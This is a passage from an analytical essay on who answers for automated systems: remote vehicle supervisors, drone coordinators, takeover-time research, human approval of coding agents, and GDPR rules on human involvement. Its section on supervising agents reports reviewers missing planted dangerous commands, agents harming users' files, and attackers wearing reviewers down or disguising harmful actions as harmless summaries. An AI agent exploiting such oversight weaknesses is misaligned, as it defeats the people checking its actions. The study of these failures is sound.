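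Section 104 may not protect her at either time from a more serious charge, such as manslaughter if the motorcyclist dies. Widen and Koopman wanted legislatures to remove this uncertainty, but Utah has removed it only for traffic and motor vehicle laws.

The civil results differ even more. In Germany and Britain, the motorcyclist can claim from the car's insurer without proving that Lena was at fault. Utah allows a $100,000 claim without proof of fault, but not for Level 3, so the motorcyclist must show that Lena was negligent or that the car was defective. The Utah Legislature's 2026 amendments also limit damages for pain and other non-economic losses to $1 million unless the victim died.

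At 6 seconds, a Utah jury may find that Lena had not yet had a fair chance to respond, and the motorcyclist would then have to prove a defect in the software. At 12 seconds, Lena's inattention is easier to prove and her insurance is more likely to pay. A motorcyclist in Utah is therefore worse off if the person in the car did nothing wrong.

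## Overseers outside the vehicle: remote staff, technical supervisors and drone fleets

Packin, Vasquez, Aziz Riad and McGee could all reach the controls. Many driverless vehicles carry only passengers, or nobody, and the person who helps when something goes wrong works remotely, possibly in another country. *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, by the journalist Yoshida, describes a Tesla robotaxi that got stuck in a construction zone in Austin, Texas. The passenger called a support worker, who said she could see the problem. The car took about four minutes to reverse, edge forward and get clear while people operating heavy machinery made room for it, and Yoshida could not tell who had been driving.

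### Driving, assisting and monitoring from a distance

Susanna Gallun, an attorney and transportation researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told Yoshida that there are three kinds of remote work to consider:

- In remote driving, the worker operates the vehicle from somewhere other than the driver's seat. SAE's standard classes this person as a driver.
- In remote assistance, the automated system does the driving and the worker helps when it doesn't know what to do. The worker might confirm that an object in the road is an empty bag, suggest a route or give the car permission to proceed.
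- In remote monitoring, the worker watches video or vehicle data and waits for an alert. SAE does not define this as a separate role.

Monitoring is hard to classify because SAE counts watching the road as part of driving. A worker is doing some of the driving if she watches live video so that she can brake in time, even if she never touches a button, but not if she only waits for a warning light to come on.

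Not all state laws follow these engineering terms. Alabama treats a person who remotely operates a commercial vehicle as its operator under traffic and criminal law, so a remote driver there has the same duties as one in the cab. Gallun points out that this person might be in the Philippines and have no Alabama licence. Texas names the driving system as the operator, which in her view replaces claims against a driver with claims about the product and the company. Neither rule clearly covers a remote assistant who gives a car bad advice.

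### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany created a separate legal role for remote overseers in 2021, when it added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act. These sections allow vehicles to operate without a driver in approved areas. Each vehicle needs a "technical supervisor" (Technische Aufsicht), a natural person who does not count as the driver but can switch off the autonomous function and approve manoeuvres from outside.

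Suppose Lena supervises driverless shuttle buses. A lorry is unloading in front of one of them, and the only way past crosses a solid white line. Because the shuttle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it makes a safe stop. It then proposes driving around the lorry and sends Lena the data she needs to judge whether that is safe. If she approves, the shuttle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

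Section 1f gives Lena four duties. She must:

- assess a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, and approve it if the data let her judge the situation and it would not endanger traffic
- switch off the autonomous function without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary
- assess the vehicle's signals about its own condition and take any safety measures they call for
- contact the passengers without delay after a safe stop, and take any measures needed for road safety.

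Each of these duties begins with something the vehicle does. The driver of a Level 3 car must also take over when obvious circumstances require it, even without a warning, but section 1f contains no such rule for the technical supervisor. This fits the technical requirements in section 1e, which say that the vehicle must manage without constant supervision and make a safe stop by itself if it loses its radio link to Lena.

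As the shuttle's keeper, the bus company must maintain the systems needed for autonomous driving, make sure someone follows the traffic rules that don't concern driving itself, and make sure someone performs the supervisor's tasks. It must also store the data the Act requires, including the supervisor's interventions. If nobody is at Lena's desk when a shuttle signals for help, the company has failed in its own duty.

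The keeper is strictly liable to anyone the shuttle injures, as with any car, and must insure the technical supervisor as well as itself. The presumption of fault in section 18 applies to drivers, so a victim who sued Lena personally would have to prove that she was careless. This seems fair, because she sees only what the shuttle sends her and the company decides how many shuttles she supervises.

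Lena's legal position changes if she drives a rental car to a customer by video, from a desk with a steering wheel and pedals. Germany's remote-driving regulation, the Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung, which took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial, treats the person at the remote controls as the vehicle's driver. Lena then has a driver's duties, including watching the road throughout the journey. German law has separate rules for the person who approves, who also has duties.

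### Britain's licensed operator

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act deals with the same problem mainly by giving companies responsibility. If a vehicle's self-driving feature needs no user-in-charge, a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" must oversee the journey and is responsible for detecting and responding to problems. Its licence will depend on good repute, sound finances and competence. The scheme, like the user-in-charge immunity, is not yet in force, and ministers still have to write the detailed licensing rules.

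The authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the operator for other aspects of the journey. The regulator will look to the authorised entity if a shuttle runs a red light, and to the operator if the shuttle breaks down on a level crossing and nobody answers its call for ten minutes. One company may hold both roles, which would avoid disputes between two companies over who is responsible.

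A vehicle that needs someone in a control room ready to brake fails the self-driving test, so the operator cannot rely on its staff for emergency braking. A worker who does that job looks much more like a remote driver.

The section 53 offence, which Lena would commit by climbing into the back seat, also covers empty cars. Suppose Jonas's car has only the motorway feature, which needs a user-in-charge, and he sends it home empty. He commits the offence even if the car drives perfectly, because nobody is in position to take over and no licensed company is overseeing the trip. MJ Rathbun's operator also left a machine running unsupervised, but section 53 applies only to vehicles.

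### Koopman's trolley

Philip Koopman, the vehicle safety engineer who warned about Level 3 cars and criminal law, thinks a remote worker does not stop being a driver because her employer calls her an assistant. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, he imagines a trolley that follows a fixed path along a public road, so the only decisions left are when to stop and when to go. In each version of the scenario, a worker wrongly sends the trolley through a red light and it hits someone.

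| Scenario | What the worker does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sits in the vehicle and works the accelerator and brake |
| 2 | Uses the same controls from a remote centre, with a video feed |
| 3 | Presses "stop" or "go" on a touchscreen |
| 4 | Watches while the vehicle makes its own decisions, and corrects its mistakes |
| 5 | Does the same, but the vehicle also stops when unsure and asks whether the light is red or green |
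| 6a | Works in a call centre and connects to a vehicle only when it asks that question |
| 6b | Does the same; investigators find that the button press is one of many inputs to a machine-learning system |
| 7 | Does the same, under the new job title of "remote assistant" |

The worker in the first scenario is plainly a driver, even without a steering wheel. Moving her to another building or replacing her pedals with buttons changes nothing important. Koopman argues that she is still driving in scenario 6b, because the company trained the software to move the trolley when she presses "go". Between 6b and 7 the company changes only her title and the description on its website, so he says she must be a driver in both scenarios or neither.

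An argument built from small steps can mislead, because small changes can add up to a large one. The worker's responsibility changes between scenarios 5 and 6a. Until then, she has to watch constantly and is at fault if the trolley runs a red light while she is looking away. In the call centre, she cannot be at fault for a red light if the trolley sent her no request about it. Koopman accepts this and treats a failure to send a request as a failure of the automation.

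There is still a very strong argument for the narrower claim that she is responsible for the answers she gives, whatever her job title. She looked at a red light and said it was green, and the trolley moved because of her answer.

### Is advice control?

The industry replies that a remote assistant gives the car information and the car decides how to use it. According to Yoshida, Mauricio Peña, chief safety officer of the robotaxi company Waymo, told a Senate hearing that staff in the Philippines give its vehicles "an input". He said the vehicle is always in charge of the driving. SAE's definition of remote assistance is consistent with his account, though Koopman objects that SAE did not write the standard to settle who owes a legal duty of care.

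The reply works well for advice such as a detour around a closed street, because the car still has to detect a child running into the road and can do that without the assistant. It works badly for the traffic light. The car requested help because it could not tell red from green, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

In January 2024, a Waymo robotaxi ran a red light because a remote worker gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider, presumably reacting to the car, lost control and fell, but no injuries were reported. Koopman also cites a National Transportation Safety Board description of a case in which a remote worker contributed to a robotaxi's failure to stop for a school bus.

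Whether the system can catch the worker's mistake is a better test than the worker's job title. German law (section 1e) requires a shuttle to check any manoeuvre that Lena specifies and to make a safe stop instead if the manoeuvre would endanger people. But this protects people only from dangers the shuttle can recognise, so Lena also has to assess the situation before she approves anything.

Koopman worries that if the remote worker isn't a driver, victims will have to bring product liability claims, which are expensive and hard to win. He says companies are immune from negligence claims over harm caused by their technology. That seems too strong, because an employer is normally liable for an employee's carelessness whether or not the employee was driving, and a remote assistant could owe a duty of care simply because strangers depend on her answer. Gallun agrees that the ordinary rule would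 treat a remote worker this way, but says statutes naming the system as the driver put remote assistance in a "gray zone". A victim in Texas might therefore spend years arguing about whom to sue.

Legislatures could remove that uncertainty without deciding whether assistants are drivers. Germany did so by giving the technical supervisor duties suited to the job. Koopman's position is similar in practice. He argues that anyone whose advice is very likely to change a vehicle's behaviour in a way that matters for safety should owe other road users a duty of care. Calling an assistant a driver as well adds little, and could impose duties that can't be performed from a call centre.

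### Drones: from one pilot to a company

American drone rules are moving from individual to corporate responsibility. Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, introduced in 2016 for drones under 55 pounds, makes one person, the "remote pilot in command", directly responsible for each flight and the final authority over it. The pilot needs a certificate, which requires a knowledge test but no flying test, and must normally keep the drone in sight. Without a waiver, nobody may fill this role for more than one drone at a time.

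Flying a drone beyond visual line of sight, which deliveries and pipeline inspections usually require, also needs a waiver. Pilot Institute, a training company, gives the example of a pipeline operator with 20 waivers. On 7 August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a new Part 108 that would make such flights routine for drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including cargo. The FAA expects these drones to fly themselves most of the time. In its explanation of the proposal, quoted by DroneXL (2025), it describes a "corporate responsibility model".

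| | Part 107 | Part 108 as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the flight | The remote pilot in command | The operating company, through an operations supervisor |
| Who oversees the aircraft | The same pilot | A flight coordinator, if the manufacturer's instructions require one |
| FAA pilot certificate | Required | Not required for either role |
| Control during flight | The pilot can fly by hand | Simple commands, such as a new altitude or heading |
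| Aircraft per person | One, without a waiver | Set by the manufacturer's instructions, with FAA review |

The "operator" in the proposed Part 108 is usually a company, and the person watching the screen is a "flight coordinator". Under Missouri's drink-driving law, by contrast, a man asleep at the wheel was the operator.

According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training and compliance with the aircraft's limits. Flight coordinators oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. They need at least five hours' experience with the make and model within the previous 12 months, but no medical certificate.

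The proposal would ban joysticks, throttles and other manual controls, leaving coordinators with buttons or a touchscreen for simple commands. DroneXL notes that an aircraft could fly with nobody monitoring it if the manufacturer shows that it needs no coordinator and the FAA agrees.

The FAA argues that it can drop the pilot certificate because safety under Part 107 depends heavily on what the pilot knows, whereas under Part 108 it would depend on the aircraft's technology and the company's procedures. According to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), many operators objected that a ban on manual control would remove human intervention as a last safeguard and halt operations that rely on skilled pilots. DroneUp, a drone company, opposed removing the remote pilot and called "flight coordinator" an ambiguous term.

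The objection about control is the stronger one. A coordinator who can change an aircraft's heading but cannot steer it by hand may be unable to save it when the automation fails, and it would be unfair to judge her afterwards as if she had been its pilot. The proposal reduces that risk by making the supervisor and the company answer for safety. But the supervisor is also an individual, whom the FAA describes in its explanation as "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" all of the company's drone operations. The supervisor could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone if the company grants the title without power over budgets and staffing.

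### No final rule yet

The wording of Part 108 was not yet final as of 3 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House's regulatory review office had been reviewing the final rule since 10 July. Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal to issue the final rule, which makes the deadline 7 December. The FAA had published the proposal nearly a year late.

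The division of responsibility could still change. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on the devices that make aircraft electronically visible and on the proposal that some crewed aircraft should give way to drones. It did not reopen comment on removing the remote pilot, which may mean that it considered that part settled. Until a final rule takes effect, the remote pilot in command remains responsible for flights under Part 107, including those beyond visual line of sight under a waiver.

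### When one person oversees many machines

Someone responsible for 20 shuttles cannot watch all their roads the way a driver watches one, so a duty of constant attention no longer makes sense. She has to have a duty to respond to alerts instead, and the shuttles have to detect their own problems and stay safe until she responds. Germany's rules for the technical supervisor follow this pattern.

Suppose that each of Lena's 20 shuttles needs help about once an hour, at random times, and each request takes her two minutes. She is busy for 40 minutes in every hour, so roughly two out of three requests have to wait while she deals with another. With ten shuttles, about one in three has to wait. If a shuttle is safe only when she answers at once, both fleets are too large for her, however attentive she is.

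Requests also tend to arrive together. A storm or a network failure can affect every vehicle in a city within minutes, so a workload that is manageable on an ordinary day may be impossible when help matters most. The Part 108 proposal would address this by barring companies from assigning a flight coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions, according to Autonomy Global (2025), a drone industry publication.

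The proposal sets no single number of aircraft per coordinator. The manufacturer must state the ratio in its instructions, and the FAA would assess case by case any plans to fly several drones at once. A company delivering packages under the simpler of two kinds of approval could have at most 100 aircraft in its fleet, regardless of the number of coordinators. Pilot Institute adds that staff could work no more than 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week.

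A manufacturer has a commercial reason to state a high ratio, since a drone that needs fewer staff is cheaper to run. Records could provide a check, because companies would have to log the date, time and duration of each flight and the name of the person assigned to it. After a crash, an investigator could work out how many other aircraft the coordinator was responsible for at the time.

That number affects who is to blame. A pilot who flies two drones at once without a waiver breaks Part 107 herself. If a flight coordinator misses an alert because her employer gave her 30 drones and three need help, the employer probably broke the proposed rule before she made any mistake. The coordinator could still be at fault for ignoring an alert when she had nothing else to do, as Vasquez was for looking away from the only road she had to watch.

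## Experiments on watching automation and taking back control

Traffic laws on automation assume that people can keep watching a machine that rarely fails, or can take control from it when it signals them to. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly in driving simulators. Some evidence now exists on people who supervise AI agents, much of it from a company that sells such agents.

### Seconds to the first response

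*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. Typically, a person sat in a simulator, often doing another task, while the car drove itself. When a warning sounded or a hazard appeared, the researchers timed how long the person took to brake, steer or press a button. The average was 2.72 seconds.

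Averages for different groups ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so its members probably saw no reason to hurry. By comparing conditions within the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues found several things that changed the response time:

| Circumstance | Average effect on the first response |
|---|---|
| More time available before the system reaches its limit | 1.35 seconds slower |
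| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Looking at something that needs no hands | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Warning by sound or vibration instead of light alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of warning each come from five or fewer studies. Even so, the table supports Britain's plan to let a user-in-charge read on the car's built-in screen but not on a phone, and the Bundesrat's request for more than a visual warning.

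Takeover times are probably shorter in the laboratory than on the road because participants get practice. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant in a Delft simulator went through nine takeovers, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the car began to drive itself. The owner of a Level 3 car might go weeks without a request, and would presumably respond more slowly than a participant on their ninth takeover.

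Average takeover times are also a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers take. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the meta-analysis used group means, so individuals could have taken much longer. They add that collisions are the outliers. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses.

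The share of drivers who miss a ten-second limit depends heavily on how response times are distributed. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a symmetrical bell curve, about 100 of every 100,000 takeover requests would take more than ten seconds, compared with about 1,200 if they followed a lognormal curve, a common shape for skewed data.

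Some drivers have taken much longer than ten seconds. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 people at Southampton University, who needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when nothing was urgent, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. It is hard to tell how many of the slow drivers could have been quicker. Zhang and colleagues similarly call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. A court applying German law would also want to know whether a driver could have been quicker, since it has to decide whether the driver hesitated culpably.

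### Seconds to steady driving

All these times end when the driver first uses the controls. Liang and colleagues note that researchers usually count turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. In a Level 3 simulator experiment, *Highly automated driving*, people who might be reading a text had eight seconds to regain control and could do so by pushing a button on the steering wheel, which a driver can do without having seen a motorcyclist ahead.

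In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied how drivers take back control from automation. They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway with a 70 mph limit. On one drive the automation switched off every six minutes, and on another it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. Each time, the person drove for a minute before the automation came back on.

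For the first ten seconds the drivers made few steering corrections. Then the corrections and the car's wandering within its lane both increased sharply, and settled only after about 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph a car covers about 1.25 km in 40 seconds.

Drivers can put a hand on the wheel quickly because the movement is close to a reflex. To drive safely, they also have to work out where the other vehicles are, decide whether to brake or steer, and get used to how the car responds. A driver who skips part of this may act sooner and drive worse. Two papers from November 2026 therefore warn against using the speed of a takeover to measure its safety. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), which studied Level 2 cars in ordinary use, calls for measures such as the hardest braking and the distance to the vehicle ahead.

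The other paper, *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a puff of peppermint could support an audible warning after 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving. Response times, safety margins and participants' own ratings did not improve or worsen together. With 33 usable takeovers from 18 people, the experiment can't show which warning is best. It does suggest that drivers may not perceive a signal the car sends, since people reported smelling the peppermint in only two of eight trials when the researchers triggered its release three seconds before the sound.

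### What ten seconds is enough for

The ten-second minimum in UN Regulation 157 gives most people time to stop what they are doing and take hold of the wheel. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of 17 studies for the view that ten seconds is adequate, and another review for the view that anything under seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver.

It is much less certain that ten seconds is enough for steady driving. Merat's experiment measured time from when the automation switched off, whereas the ten seconds in Regulation 157 pass while the car is still driving itself. A driver who uses that time to look around should settle into steady driving sooner than Merat's participants did, but the experiment doesn't show how much sooner.

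Britain's transition period must be long enough for the user to take control. Ten seconds is more than enough for most people if "control" means first touching the controls, but the period may need to be longer if it means driving as a careful and competent driver would.

Rewarding a fast takeover also carries a risk. If Lena grabs the wheel after three seconds, she has responded promptly under German law, and in Britain she becomes an ordinary driver again at that moment. She may be least able to drive well just when she becomes responsible for the driving. It would help if the car kept its emergency braking and lane-keeping on for the next half minute, and if courts judged her driving in that time by what someone who had just taken over could manage.

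Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers take back control better when the warning gives them more time than they need, but do worse when it comes unnecessarily early, partly because they may take it for a false alarm. They suggest that the car predict how long this driver will need in this situation and add a margin. That makes sense as engineering, but if the user's legal deadline changed from one journey to the next, the car would need to display it. The Department for Transport has asked for evidence on how safely people resume driving, and data on the minute after the handover would be more useful to it than more reaction times.

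At Level 2, a warning can't replace watching. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* tested two real cars in situations that made them leave their lane. On average, one car warned the driver 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane and the other 0.47 seconds before, about a fifth of the average response time in the meta-analysis.

### Whether people keep watching

People tend to monitor a task less closely as a machine takes over more of it. In earlier simulator work by Merat's group, drivers looked at the centre of the road less as automation increased, and turned to other activities such as watching a DVD. The Tempe driver's long glances away from the road were an extreme case of this tendency.

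A system that checks where people are looking can counteract this. When the automation in Merat's experiment switched off because of inattention, about half the drivers had learned by the third time to keep their eyes on the road, and only one triggered all nine switch-offs. But drivers steered less steadily after these switch-offs than after the regular ones, and their eyes kept wandering for up to 40 seconds. Switching off the automation therefore teaches drivers to watch the road, but it is dangerous to do while they are distracted. Warning them first, while the car is still driving itself, seems much safer.

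### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's AI models. The most detailed figures are for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months.

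In August, Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of permission prompts for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for a whole task. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for anyone to judge the action. For instance, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. The sample includes only reported problems, so it can't show how often approval goes well.

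### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 testers, whom it paid to take part in a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. The command was refused by 143 testers, or 13.6%. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

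Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which software checks each action and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught six that the software missed, so a human reviewer alongside it would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point. In August the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

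The company published these figures to justify a change to its own product, and the testers had no files of their own to lose. Someone protecting real work might read more carefully, but a tired employee who doesn't know anyone is watching might read less. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims but accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour.

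People do better when checking is their only task, but the improvement is smaller than one might hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with an annual aquarium pass, and 10 of 12 attempts at it ended with a wrong result.

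In the last study, participants had about five minutes to decide whether each of eight finished answers was correct. Half the answers were wrong. Participants checked some answers using the agent's usual display of its steps and others using a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 73% | 77% |
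| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more errors with the new display, and those who missed an error were more sure of themselves. In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking "automation bias". With 12 people, the differences between the displays are very uncertain, but participants missed nearly half the errors even under such favourable conditions, which is a poor result for any rule that relies on a person's final check.

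### Inattention or justified trust

A 97% approval rate is compatible with careful reading. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. A careful user rejects those 10 and another 20 that are harmless but unhelpful, and so approves 97%. An inattentive user who rejects 30 at random has the same approval rate but will probably catch none of the dangerous requests.

In its February study, Anthropic argues for the more flattering explanation, that experienced users have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This would account for the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions. Among the company's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on software practitioners, reports that some set limits in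 advance or review the result afterwards, so someone who clicks through prompts may still check the work.

The rise in interruptions does not by itself show that users were paying closer attention. A user who has turned off approvals can object only by interrupting, so some increase would follow even if they paid no more attention than before. In 32% of the interruptions that Anthropic classified, users supplied missing context or corrections, but in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it.

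The August experiment is much harder to reconcile with careful supervision. The command was plainly dangerous, so a tester who read and understood it had no good reason to approve it, however reliable the agent had been. Most testers had evidently stopped reading closely. That could still be a reasonable response to dozens of harmless prompts, and people can be inattentive because they trust a system. It is more useful to ask whether the agent was reliable enough, and the possible harm small enough, to justify not reading. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage when a question is worth their time.

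Several kinds of data would help to answer it:

- how often users reject dangerous requests planted in their real work, along with how often they reject safe ones
- whether approvals fall when researchers secretly make the agent less reliable, as they should if trust depends on performance
- whether people spend longer on requests that could do more damage
- how much harm follows when a company assigns users to manual or automatic approval at random.

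Anthropic has published something close to the last of these, but without random assignment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested. People choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Sending a human reviewer more requests may make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with every request and concludes that it is safest to send far fewer than all requests. This result comes from a model rather than an experiment on people, but the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is consistent with it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a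 human.

### From the road to the screen

The driving results apply only partly to AI agents. A car keeps moving while it waits for the driver, but an agent that asks for permission can stop until it gets an answer, so the user's reaction time hardly matters. If the user has turned off approvals, though, the agent may delete a folder before anyone could object, and a ten-second warning would help only if the agent waited the ten seconds before acting.

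Understanding what an agent has done also takes far longer than looking up at a road. Participants in the Microsoft-led study spent nearly four minutes on each answer and still missed errors. One said that after missing a point in the agent's work, "it's hard for me to go back". Merat's 40 seconds may be a better guide than the 2.72-second average because it measures recovery of control rather than the first response, but even 40 seconds seems short for a long agent session.

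Almost any licensed driver can recognise a ladder in the lane, but a user may read every word of a command and not know what it will do. An agent would have to explain the consequences before anyone could fairly blame the user for approving the command. A Level 3 driver may respond slowly because requests to take over are rare and surprising, whereas someone who sees hundreds of prompts a day gets used to clicking "approve".

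The driver also has a strong personal reason to respond, because a crash could injure them, while a person whose agent publishes an attack on a stranger faces no such danger. An agent's overseer may also face people who want the oversight to fail. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attackers wearing reviewers down with requests, or showing them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. Simulator studies of tired drivers include no opponent who chooses when to send those requests.

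## EU and UK rules on when human involvement in an AI decision counts

Regulators in Europe already have to judge, under data protection law, whether someone who clicked "approve" really took part in a decision. This comes up when software helps to decide who gets a loan, a job or a benefit. The answer determines what the organisation using the software must do, but it doesn't make the person who clicked personally liable.

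### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The right covers decisions that have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The EU's Court of Justice reads it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

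The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having someone else formally take the last step. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan, relied on a version of this argument. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency gave OQ her score but withheld the factors behind it and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

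In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit agency's calculation of a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA, the agency in the case, would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not do so because it generally didn't know how the scoring worked. The privacy lawyer Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply falls on the agency rather than just on the lender.

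SCHUFA's defence resembles Waymo's statement that its remote staff only give the car "an input", except that in SCHUFA's case the machine gives the advice and a bank takes the final step. In both cases it is more useful to ask how far the advice determines the outcome than who formally acts last.

However, the court did not specify how carefully a bank employee must examine an application before the refusal stops being automated. Following the score in nearly every case does not prove that a bank's staff are careless, because careful staff might also follow a good score that often.

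The Court ruled on another credit check in February 2025. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment. The Court decided that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used her data. Without one, neither she nor a human reviewer has much basis for challenging the result.

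### Uber's deactivated drivers

The Dutch data protection authority applied Article 22 to Uber in August 2026 and fined it €824,990,000. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system temporarily blocked drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, and blocked some permanently if the low ratings continued. This happened between 2018 and 2022, and the investigation began with complaints from 171 drivers in France.

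The French regulator, the CNIL, attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process" (*Automated decisions*, 2026). Uber disagrees and has appealed. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). That reply will help Uber only if someone reviewed these deactivations while still able to change them. A written policy, or a driver's appeal after losing a week's income, would not show that a human took part in the original decision.

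### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

UK law had the same Article 22 until the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it. Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour.

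The Act also now lets organisations take most significant decisions without human involvement, provided that they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Ministers can make regulations declaring that particular kinds of human involvement are or are not meaningful.

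The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who has a "reject" button and never looks at the screen would pass this test but almost certainly fail the one for everyone else, which depends on what the person does.

### What a reviewer must be able to do

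The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the main test in draft guidance. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a human reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
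- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to do this for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, since that happens before anyone decides about a particular person. In an ICO example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late. If a manager reviews the data and then chooses to issue a warning, the involvement is meaningful.

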